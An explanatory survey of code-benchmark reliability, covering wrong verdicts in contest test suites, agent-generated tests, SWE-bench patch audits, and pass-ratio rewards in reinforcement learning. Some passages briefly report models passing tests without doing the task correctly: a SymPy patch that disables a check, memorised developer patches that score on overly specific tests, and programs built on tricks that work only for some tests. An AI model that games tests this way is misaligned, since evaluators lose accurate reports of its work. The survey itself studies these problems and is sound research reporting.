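Extended suites like HumanEval+ rely on one reference solution, whereas this audit used eight. With one reference, it would still have detected 92.5% of the 589 failures, and with three it would have detected all of them. In the 44 or so cases that one reference would have missed, the reference presumably made the same mistake as the submission, so their outputs matched.

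Three references look sufficient in this comparison, which includes only failures that had already survived every check, so it can't show how often a few references would make a correct program fail. The 125 withdrawn failures are better evidence on that point. Xie and colleagues compared the outputs of the eight references with those of up to 80 other accepted programs, and in these cases most of the other programs agreed with the failed submission rather than the references.

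Of the 125 cases, 123 came from one problem, so most of that problem's reference solutions probably shared a mistake. Without the larger vote, the problem would have accounted for 17% of the 729 failures that recurred reliably.

A larger vote can also be wrong. In a second experiment, on Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues compared the outputs of human solutions with those of programs written by language models. On 15 inputs, the most common answer among the models' programs outvoted the human one. Brute force showed that the human answer was right on 13 of these. The other two inputs were too large for brute force, so Xie and colleagues judged them by analogy. For one AtCoder problem, a newly written solver was based on the same misreading of the statement as the faulty submissions, until brute force revealed the mistake. Xie and colleagues withdrew the 123 failures because of a vote,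 so some of those programs may be faulty after all. If so, the count is too low, which is the safer error in an audit.

### From 589 to 906

Claude Code's inputs exposed 597 confirmed faulty submissions, and those of the other three agents exposed between 514 and 576 each. The five agents' lists overlap and together contain 906 different submissions, including 317 that Codex CLI missed.

The validators affected this combined count even more than the votes did. They removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the task forbade, leaving 906. Without validators, the audit would have reported about twice as many faulty programs, with no valid evidence against more than half of them. The validators removed none of Codex CLI's 589 submissions, so agents evidently differ in how carefully they follow a task's rules.

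The validators themselves seem reliable. Xie and colleagues tested them on 62 inputs that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a supposed tree that contained a cycle, and the validators rejected all 62. By the 3/n rule for passing n tests, they could still miss about 5% of such inputs. One of the researchers also checked 203 of the 906 findings and upheld all 203.

The count of 906 is a minimum. Some of the 1,094 may also fail on permitted inputs, but the agents didn't look for such failures. Xie and colleagues also left out programs whose only fault was being too slow, and the agents wrote at most 50 inputs per problem.

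The 906 make up 4.4% of the sample. This rate can't be generalized to all of AtCoder, because the problems were all of medium difficulty and the sample contains only the first submissions to each. But even a perfect test suite would appear to reject at least 4.4% of the correct programs in this sample. If verdicts on other sites are similarly unreliable, a difference of one or two points between very good suites may be due to wrong verdicts.

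AtCoder's official suites still compare well with generated ones. Xie and colleagues also ran 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, and counted how many failed with a wrong answer or a crash. The official suites caught 93.6% of them, the five agents' suites between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs 82.7%. The official suites caught 1,136 submissions that Codex CLI's inputs missed. The two kinds of suite catch partly different mistakes, so running both is better than replacing one with the other.

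### A comparison on new problems

An agent may remember old AtCoder problems from its training. For a fairer comparison of methods, Xie and colleagues took 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, after the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Claude Code. They collected 596 programs by language models that compiled and passed the public examples, and found mistakes in 63 of them. They then reconstructed several earlier methods and measured what share of the 63 a random selection of each method's inputs would catch:

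| Method | 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.223 | 0.570 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| CodeContests+ | 0.205 | 0.531 | 0.725 | 0.809 |
| EvalPlus-style | 0.123 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.711 |
| CodeContests | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.403 | 0.505 |
| Random inputs | 0.175 | 0.265 | 0.377 | 0.453 |

With 50 inputs, Claude Code would miss about three of the 63 faulty programs, CodeContests+ about 12 and the EvalPlus-style generator about 18. With only one input, random generation does better than either mutation method, but additional random inputs soon stop exposing new mistakes.

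The 63 programs include only ones that at least one of the compared methods had caught, so mistakes that they all missed don't count against any of them. The 0.952 is therefore not the share of all faulty programs that Claude Code catches. Selecting programs this way doesn't seem to favour Claude Code in particular, because at least one other method had also caught each of the 63.

The sample is small too. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Code's lead over CodeContests+ runs from 0.028 to 0.331 with 50 inputs and includes zero with 20. The CodeContests+ result also comes from a single run. When Xie and colleagues ran the method four times with a different model on 19 of the problems, its coverage ranged from 0.158 to 0.677.

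The conditions also put the mutation methods at a disadvantage. CodeContests originally mutated hidden tests as well as public examples, but only the examples were available here. EvalPlus relies on Python's data types, while Codeforces programs read plain text, so the reconstruction had to use guesses about whether each item was a number or a word. The ranking is probably right for new contest problems, but it is weak evidence of how EvalPlus performs on the Python functions Liu and colleagues designed it for.

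Part of the agent's advantage comes from running code while it writes the tests. On the same 19 problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90.3% of 62 faulty programs when it worked as an agent, and 66.5% on average when it had to answer in one step. Mixing the inputs from four one-step answers raised the one-step figure to 79.0%, and the remaining gap with the agent could be due to chance.

### Tests aimed at one program

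The agents in the AtCoder audit wrote tests without seeing the programs the tests would judge. *CodeHacker*, by Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that reads a particular submission and looks for an input that makes it fail. Codeforces contestants do the same to each other's programs and call it hacking.

Shi and colleagues started from about 6,000 submissions on which the CodeContests+ tests and the official verdicts disagreed. Before attacking any submissions, the agent tries to make the problem's validator and checker give wrong results, and repairs them if it succeeds. For each submission it attacks, it then reads the code, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and writes a generator for an input meant to make the program fail. If a program compares strings by their hashes, for example, the agent can construct two different strings with the same hash.

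With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent broke 64.83% of the submissions it attacked, but only 23.76% when the model's reasoning was turned off. Adding the successful inputs to CodeContests+ raised the share of incorrect programs rejected from 85.72% to 96.31% on problems with a single right answer. Some of this gain probably comes from how it was measured, because the measurement includes programs that the old tests had accepted, and the agent wrote the inputs to break such programs.

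The effect on new programs written by language models is better evidence, and it is much smaller. Pass@1 fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points, for example from 83.3% to 81.6% for DeepSeek V3.2. This is about what one would expect, since a model's score should fall by about two points if 18% of its programs are wrong and the new tests catch a further 11% of those. GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini-3.0-Flash, which Shi and colleagues emphasise, but the two were only 0.2 points apart both before and after, so this could easily be chance.

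The study also casts doubt on earlier figures for wrong rejections. Zhou and colleagues had found that CodeContests rejected 46.3% of correct programs, while Shi and colleagues found that it rejected about 1% on problems with a single right answer. Shi and colleagues first removed the forbidden inputs, which made up more than a quarter of the CodeContests tests, so those inputs probably caused many of the earlier rejections. CodeContests+ rejected 31.6% of correct programs in the study by Zhou and colleagues and about 4% in the one by Shi and colleagues. Forbidden inputs can't be the main reason for that gap, because the validators used by Shi and colleagues accepted 99.66% of the CodeContests+ inputs. Shi and colleagues tested only C++ programs and copied Codeforces' compiler setup, so differences in language, compiler or machine may account for much of the gap.

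Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, look for mistakes without a reference solution. They trained a model to take two programs for the same problem and find an allowed input on which their outputs differ. If that input has only one right answer, at least one of the programs is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

In one example, a program receives a list of numbers and repeatedly removes two neighbours, scoring the difference between them, to reach the highest possible total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program returns 159 and another returns 167, but the benchmark's tests had accepted both.

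The list is short enough to work out by hand. Neighbouring numbers are removed in pairs until one is left, so that number must have an even number of others on each side. It can only be 98, 2, 25 or 96, and the best totals in these cases are 157, 99, 122 and 159. The right answer is 159, reached by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79. The program that returns 167 must be pairing numbers that are never neighbours.

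### When the reference is a developer's patch

SWE-bench tests models on repairs to real software projects. The model receives the project's code and a report of a problem, called an issue, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The reference is the patch the project's developers used to fix the issue, and they wrote most of the relevant tests at the same time. In 2024, OpenAI had developers check part of the benchmark and released the 500 tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

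Generating tests for a whole project is harder than for a single function. An input may be an entire database or a web request, and the test has to go in the right file and load the right parts of the project. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose where to add new tests, narrowing its search from files to functions to lines, and then write them. They ran the developers' patch and the generated patches on these tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

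One task asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test has values missing from both the x and y lists. A patch by an IBM agent removes the missing values from each list separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths. The patch passes the original test but fails a new one in which only x has a missing value.

UTBoost found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tests it added rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. In SWE-bench Lite, it found insufficient tests in 23 of the 300 tasks, and the added tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed.

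Yu and colleagues also found that when the log entry for a test took up two lines, the program that reads the test results could record a comment as the test's name and lose the result. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong acceptances in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in Lite, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the new tests and this correction removed the passes of 345 patches. Fixing the program would have been enough for almost half of the corrections in SWE-bench Verified.

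The corrections changed 11 of 45 ranks on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, four tasks ahead of an agent named devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's no longer counted as passing, which left both agents at 53.6%.

### Why a different patch isn't always wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found another weakness that can be fixed without new tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. They ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents. After excluding tests of coding style and tests with inconsistent results, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the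 agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

PatchDiff, a tool built to find further mistakes, gives a language model the developers' patch and the generated one, and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Counting all 260 as wrong would have lowered the agents' scores by 17.3 points on average.

Wang, Pradel and Liu instead examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

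One of the wrong patches concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a certain setting, SymPy failed to create ordinary points because it misidentified their coordinates as imaginary. The developers fixed the check for imaginary coordinates, but the generated patch disabled it for that setting. SymPy could then create ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

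The four correct patches differed from the reference for harmless reasons. In two cases, the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue, so a patch that left it alone behaved differently. In the other two, the new test used an input that the program was never supposed to handle.

The 51 undecided cases are the most important, because they make up two thirds of the sample. In one, saving a Matplotlib figure to a file caused an error because the figure contained a "canvas" object that couldn't be saved. The generated patch leaves out the canvas, so it is missing when the figure is loaded again, whereas the developers' patch makes it available after loading. The only request in the issue is to remove the error, so either behaviour could be acceptable. A project's developers make many such choices, and an agent given only the issue has no information about them.

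Comparing outputs with a reference therefore works much less well for repairs than for a task like problem 58 of HumanEval, where the statement determines the answer for any two lists. If the undecided patches count as acceptable, about 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, and the agents' scores were 6.4 points too high on average. This is a rough estimate because it rests on 22 wrong patches in a sample of 77. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier manual check, in which Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches by an agent with GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. However, they used the full SWE-bench, which has more defective tasks than the Verified subset.

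### New tests for half of the tasks

A larger audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), reached a much more severe result. The researchers added tests to SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First, a model wrote tests for lines of code that were related to the developers' patch but that no test ran. A model then wrote faulty variants of the patch that still passed, and further tests to catch them. These variants are program mutants, but they contain plausible misunderstandings instead of small slips such as a changed symbol.

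The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches by the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. On average, the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points, and the order changed considerably. These were the results for the first four, in percent:

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | SWE-ABS | Change of rank with SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 2 to 1 |
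| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 61.2 | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 76.2 | 63.8 | 4 to 3 |

The four agents were within ten tasks of each other on the original tests, so large changes in rank aren't surprising. The drop in scores matters more, and whether it is justified depends on how many of the rejected patches are really wrong.

SWE-ABS has safeguards against rejecting correct patches. A model removes test requirements that only the developers' patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. The system also creates variants that should be correct and loosens any test that rejects them. But three language models decide by majority vote which variants count as correct, and all three could misjudge the same unstated requirement.

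The paper's main example is a requested change to how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the generated patches that passed the original test don't do this, so they fail a new test in which the password is a number. Yu, Cao and colleagues count them as wrong because the other program accepts only text. But the issue describing the change, at least as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and a developer might reasonably assume that passwords are always text.

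SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of the patches, which is between the 11.0% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated to be wrong and the 29.6% that behaved differently from the reference. The agents were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected probably differ from the reference in ways that leave their correctness undecided.

SWE-ABS added effective tests to 251 tasks, which it reports as 25 times as many as UTBoost. That figure is based on ten tasks for UTBoost, but UTBoost's own paper reports 26, which would make it about ten times as many.

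### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) is about the opposite error. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each task.

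They found serious defects in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had various problems.

One task of the first type is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers created for this purpose. The task description doesn't mention the name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before any test runs.

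In one SymPy task, the tests require more than the task description does. The developers fixed three separate issues in one function with a single patch and wrote tests for all three, but the description covers only one. A model that fixes only that issue will fail.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and defective tasks are more common among these, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 defective tasks are still 16.4% of all 500. If models could solve these only by luck, the highest possible score would be about 83.6%, and the best model was already at 80.9%.

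GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the developers' patches from memory. Overly specific tests therefore favor models that were trained on the answers, because other models can only guess the required names.

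The same benchmark, and even the same task, can have both too-lenient and too-strict tests. SWE-ABS retested only patches that had already passed, so it couldn't restore any correct patch that the original tests had rejected. The former leader's 62.2% is therefore not its true success rate either, because it is still affected by the wrong rejections that OpenAI found and perhaps by new ones from the retest.

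OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI says memorised answers are less of a problem in SWE-bench Pro, but the newer benchmark's tests may be no more thorough. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, they strengthened the tests about as often as they had in SWE-bench Verified. The best agent scored only 45.89% on SWE-bench Pro, so a low score isn't evidence that a benchmark's tests catch mistakes well.

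## 2025 and 2026: does a higher pass ratio mean a program is closer to correct?

SWE-bench gives a repair no credit if it fails any relevant test. On larger tasks, such as writing a whole program, this rule can give every model a score of zero. Many researchers therefore now report the pass ratio as well, and others use it as a reward in training. Both uses assume that a program that passes 80% of its tests is usually closer to correct than one that passes 40%. A training study from May 2026 found many cases in which the program with the higher pass ratio was the less promising one.

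### Reported beside pass@1

*Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* reports both the number of tasks solved and the average pass ratio, which sometimes rank models differently. One copy of the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on tasks in random order, and another on the same tasks ordered by code complexity. The first solved more of MBPP's 378 tasks (312 versus 306), but the second had a higher average pass ratio (84.55% versus 84.10%). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

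On harder tasks, partial credit makes up much more of the average pass ratio. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCoder*, trained a model to analyse a task's requirements before writing code. On APPS, the model's pass@1 was 18.6% and its average pass ratio was 34.6%. The figures were 9.1% and 20.7% on CodeContests, and 14.7% and 32.4% on xCodeEval, another set of contest problems. Programs that failed at least one test therefore contributed about half of the average pass ratio on each benchmark. During training, the model also saw pairs of programs for the same task and had to pick the one that passed more tests, although the paper acknowledges that the pass ratio only approximates how well a program meets the requirements.

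A variant called pass-ratio@n squares each program's ratio before averaging over n programs, which favours programs that are nearly complete. A ratio of 0.9 becomes 0.81, while 0.5 becomes 0.25. *Chain of Grounded Objectives* (Yeo, Hwang and Ma, 2025) uses it alongside pass@1 to compare prompting methods. Squaring reduces the credit for guessing but doesn't remove it, since a program that always prints YES and passes half the tests still gets 0.25.

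Pass ratios from different papers can be hard to compare. In the experiments of Yeo and colleagues, LLaMA3-8B with a plain prompt had a pass@1 of 48.5% and a squared score of 49.9% on HumanEval+. The failing programs therefore had an average squared ratio of about 0.027. Since an average can't exceed the square root of the average square, they passed at most about 17% of their tests on average. In the study that trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller Llama model had almost the same pass@1, 48.78%, but its failing programs passed about 41% of their tests. The models and prompts differ, but such a large gap may also come from how the tests were run, such as whether the runner continues after a program crashes.

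Some published ratios are impossible. *MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, using the paper's prompting method, has a pass@1 of 83.5% on HumanEval+ but an average pass ratio of 30.9%. A program that passes every test has a ratio of 100%, so the average can't be below 83.5%. Every method tested on this benchmark has an average between 29.4% and 31.3%, although pass@1 ranges from 60.4% to 88.4%. A mistake in counting the tests seems likely, perhaps a wrong total in the denominator.

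### Rebuilding whole programs

Partial credit is most common on benchmarks where the model has to write an entire program. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation. The agent has six hours to write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

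Another agent creates the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording the program's behaviour. This is the CodeScore method on a much larger scale, with a median of 770 tests per task. Any bugs in the original become part of the expected behaviour, but the agent being tested can discover them by running the program.

In May 2026, none of nine models passed all the tests for any task. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, meeting this standard on six tasks (3.0%). A program can fail 38 of 770 tests and still meet it.

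Yang and colleagues also measured the share of tests passed, but they consider it useful only for comparing models with one another. A single failed test can come from a fundamental flaw, and the ratio doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works. A compression tool that corrupts one file in 770 would have a pass ratio of 0.999 but would be unsafe to use. They still relied on the ratio when they compared the structure of the models' code with the originals, including only rebuilds that passed at least 75% of the tests, on the grounds that these behave similarly to the original.

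A low ratio can also be misleading, because some tests are very easy to pass, such as one that checks only that a program exits without an error. Yang and colleagues measured this by running a trivially incorrect program on the tests. It passed 18.5% of them on average when the agent wrote tests without quality checks, and 3.7% when a checking tool flagged weak tests for revision. They then deleted every test that the trivial program passed.

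*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) deals with easy tests by changing the formula. It has models rebuild 522 existing software projects and uses the projects' own tests. If the original code passes c tests, an empty project passes f, and the model's version passes p, the score is:

(p − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the original passes 100 tests and an empty project passes 40. A rebuild that passes 70 tests has a pass ratio of 0.70, but its score is 0.50, because it passes 30 more tests than the empty project, while the original passes 60 more. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. The models can see the tests, which also serve as the specification, so two people check a sample of the rebuilds for code written only to pass particular tests.

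Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. In October, *AgentTime* (2026) reported ProgramBench scores of 64.3% for Fable 5.1, 69.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.0% for GPT-6 Astra. These presumably include partial credit, because none of them matches a whole number of successes out of the 36 or 42 runs per model. They can't be compared with the 3.0% from May, which is the share of tasks that passed a threshold.

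Other benchmarks of this kind also use the share of tests passed. Commit0, an early one that Yang and colleagues describe, removes the code from 54 Python libraries, leaves the function names, and measures the share of the original tests that pass after a model fills in the functions. RAL-Bench asks for a complete software project from a written description. Pan and Zhang report that, with their prompting method, GPT-4o-mini passed an average of 25.8% of the functional tests and DeepSeek-R1 passed 46.2%.

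MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, is stricter and requires a rebuilt program to match the original's output exactly, including on tests the model hasn't seen. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, although it had fully solved no ProgramBench tasks. The two benchmarks use different programs and tests, so the zero on ProgramBench doesn't mean the model was unable to rebuild a program.

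O'Connell (2026) reports in *MirrorCode* that the best rebuilds of gotree, a tool for working with evolutionary trees, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They did not count as strictly solved, but Epoch AI calls them near-perfect. The pass ratio is useful here because a score of 0 would put these rebuilds level with programs that don't run. Whether the failed test matters depends on what it checks.

### When every program gets a zero

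Zeros are a bigger problem in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task, and each program receives a number, called its *reward*, based on its test results. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make programs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The usual reward for code is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. If the model writes 16 programs for a task and all of them fail, none scores above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the task. In *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, the model failed all 16 attempts on 69.52% of the training tasks. The paper's solution is to rewrite the statements of these tasks, adding explanations and pseudocode based on the reference solution, so that the model sometimes succeeds.

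A simpler solution is to use the pass ratio as the reward. Suppose a model writes four programs with pass ratios of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all four. With the pass ratio, the average reward is 0.4, so training makes the first program more likely and the last less likely.

How strongly it does so depends on the *advantage*, a number that the training method calculates from the rewards. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward μ from each reward r and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how far the rewards are spread:

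advantage = (r − μ) / σ

In the example, σ is 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Another method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average of the other programs' rewards and doesn't divide by σ. Its advantages are 0.53, 0, 0 and −0.53.

The division matters when all the programs are poor. If the four ratios were 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0, the advantages under RLOO would be ten times smaller, but under GRPO they would be the same as before. GRPO therefore gives a lead of a few tests among bad programs as much weight as a large lead among good ones.

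Some rewards give credit for even less. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program gets 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The pass ratio decides only the last 0.4, so a program that passes half its tests gets 0.8. This partial credit makes sense for a weak model that often prints nothing, but a program that prints one meaningless line gets three quarters as much reward as one that passes half its tests.

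### The same training with two rewards

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether using the pass ratio as a reward produces better models. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward and kept everything else the same. They trained all three models with GRPO, and the first also with RLOO.

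The training set had 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, and the test set had 403. Each training run had 768 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, which adds up to nearly 790,000 programs per run. For the final evaluation, the model wrote 16 programs per test problem, and only programs that passed every test counted as correct. These are the results in percent:

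| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing reward | Pass@1, pass-ratio reward | Pass@16, all-or-nothing reward | Pass@16, pass-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

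The pass ratio made almost no difference to pass@1, except for Qwen3-4B, where it did worse. Its pass@16 was about two points lower in all four comparisons.

The study provides good evidence against a large benefit from training with the pass ratio, but only weak evidence of harm. With GRPO, the first model solved 15 test problems only after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 8 only after training with the pass ratio. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The other comparisons also favor the all-or-nothing reward, but they use the same test problems. The study also gives only one result for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

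The two rewards also led to success on nearly the same training problems. Of the 3,521 problems, the first model solved 2,650 under both rewards, 774 under neither, 52 only under the all-or-nothing reward, and 45 only under the pass ratio. If partial credit had helped the model solve problems that were otherwise too hard, that 45 should be much larger.

Li and colleagues then tried two variants of the pass ratio on the same model with GRPO. The first gives harder tests more weight, an idea from Xiaomi's language model MiMo. They ran programs by three models, including the one they were training, and sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by how many programs passed them. Training with this weighting gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, no better than the plain ratio. MiMo's developers haven't published all the details of their reward, so this isn't a direct test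 of it.

The second variant uses the pass ratio for the first 256 steps and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly identical to the results with the all-or-nothing reward alone. Switching seems to avoid the loss in pass@16, but it doesn't improve on using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### Updates that cancel out

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass ratio rarely gives partial credit because programs tend to pass or fail all their tests together. They excluded groups in which all 16 programs had the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them. In the remaining groups, 47.2% of the rewards were strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of the groups had at least three different rewards.

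They next checked whether these rewards push the model towards correct programs. They took a copy of the first model from early in its training and chose 392 problems for which none of its 16 programs passed every test. For each problem, they had a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They made one small training update based on the 16 failing programs and measured how much more likely the model became to write the correct solution.

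The probability barely changed. It would not have changed at all with the all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit helped the model very little. When Li and colleagues added a correct program to the 16, the probability rose noticeably under both rewards.

That second comparison isn't quite fair, because the added program was a rewritten version of the solution whose probability was measured, so an update that favours one is bound to favour the other. The first result is also limited, because a problem has many correct solutions, and an update could make some of them more likely without affecting the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

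To find out why the change was so small, Li and colleagues repeated the update with one program at a time on 20 of the problems. Some programs made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, often within the same group of 16, so their effects partly cancelled out.

In their example, the task is to compute, for each cell in a grid of numbers, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12345. One program multiplies all the numbers together and then divides the product by each cell in turn. This gives the right answers because Python's integers can have any number of digits, but on large grids the product becomes so long that the program runs out of time. It passes 84% of the tests.

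Another program keeps only the remainder after each multiplication. Its numbers stay small, but it then computes every answer by dividing the final remainder, which doesn't work. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and the problem asks for remainders modulo 7. The full product is 30, which leaves a remainder of 2. The answer for the last cell is 2 × 3 = 6, but dividing 2 by 5 doesn't give 6. This program passes fewer tests than the slow program, so training makes it less likely and the slow program more likely.

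Li and colleagues consider the second program more helpful because they think it needs only a modest fix, whereas the first uses the wrong method. This is debatable, because a standard solution multiplies the numbers before each cell by the numbers after it, taking remainders along the way, and neither program does this. The first program is slow but works on small grids, while the second gives wrong answers even there. Someone who had only small grids would be right to prefer the first program, which has the higher pass ratio. It is the worse starting point only if the goal is a program fast enough for every test.

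### How often the ratio misleads

To see how common such cases are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failing program for the 392 problems with the correct solution and label its type of error. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small change would probably fix it, and as harmful if it used a different method, was too slow, or relied on tricks that work only for some tests.

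For 318 problems, the 16 programs included both harmful and helpful ones. In 116 of these problems (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program had a higher pass ratio than the best-scoring helpful one, which Li and colleagues call a reversal. They also found a conflict in 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), meaning that training would make at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

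A conflict rate of 57.4% doesn't show that the pass ratio is useless, because a single pair of programs among the 16 in a group is enough for a conflict. If half the programs were helpful and half harmful, and the pass ratio were unrelated to whether a program was helpful, about 98% of the groups would have a conflict. The real groups were probably less balanced, which would lower that figure.

The reversal rate is easier to interpret. In almost two thirds of the 318 problems, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one. This rate still depends partly on how many programs of each kind the model wrote, because the larger group has more chances to include a high score. Together, the two rates suggest that the pass ratio is a rough guide that often fails, which fits with the small overall effect on training.

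Both rates also depend on labels that a language model assigned. Li and colleagues checked them with GPT-5.4 as a second judge and with three other versions of the instructions, one of which hid each program's pass ratio from the judge. The reversal rate stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, so it doesn't depend much on the judge. The conflict rate varied more, from 21.5% to 57.5%. With the original instructions, GPT-5.4 found conflicts in 90 problems, while DeepSeek-R1 found them in 225. The published conflict rate of 57.4% is near the top of the range, and most of the other results are between 20% and 40%.

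### Faster and steadier learning

The pass ratio had one clear benefit in the study. With GRPO, it made the first model improve faster early in training, though the all-or-nothing reward caught up later. The effect was weaker with RLOO, perhaps because RLOO doesn't magnify small differences between poor programs. Someone limited to a short training run might therefore prefer the pass ratio. The early lead also suggests that updates from failing programs helped more than the near-zero result for single updates implies, since tiny effects can add up over many steps.

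The lead probably fades because groups with no correct program become less common as the model improves. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, only 15% of its groups of 16 attempts contain a correct program, and the model learns nothing from the all-or-nothing reward in the other 85%. Once it solves the task once in 10 attempts, about 81% of the groups contain a correct program.

On very hard tasks, the pass ratio therefore gives a steadier signal, because rewards differ within almost every group. The all-or-nothing reward gives occasional large updates and otherwise none. But a steadier signal helps only if its direction is right on average, and on the 392 problems without a correct program, the pass ratio's signal had almost no consistent direction.

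DELTA, a training study by Sun and colleagues, uses partial credit only at first. As Li and colleagues describe it, DELTA starts with the pass ratio as the reward on artificial tasks and later switches to the all-or-nothing reward, to get the model to discover algorithms it couldn't find before. The two-stage variant in the newer study switches rewards in the same way and gained nothing, but its problems were easier to learn from. With the all-or-nothing reward alone, the model eventually solved about 77% of the training problems at least once. Starting with partial credit could still let a model learn from problems it would otherwise never solve.

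The results may also not apply to other kinds of programming, because all the problems were contest-style tasks in Python. Li and colleagues note that repairing real software projects remains to be explored. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters, and they didn't tune the training settings separately for each reward.

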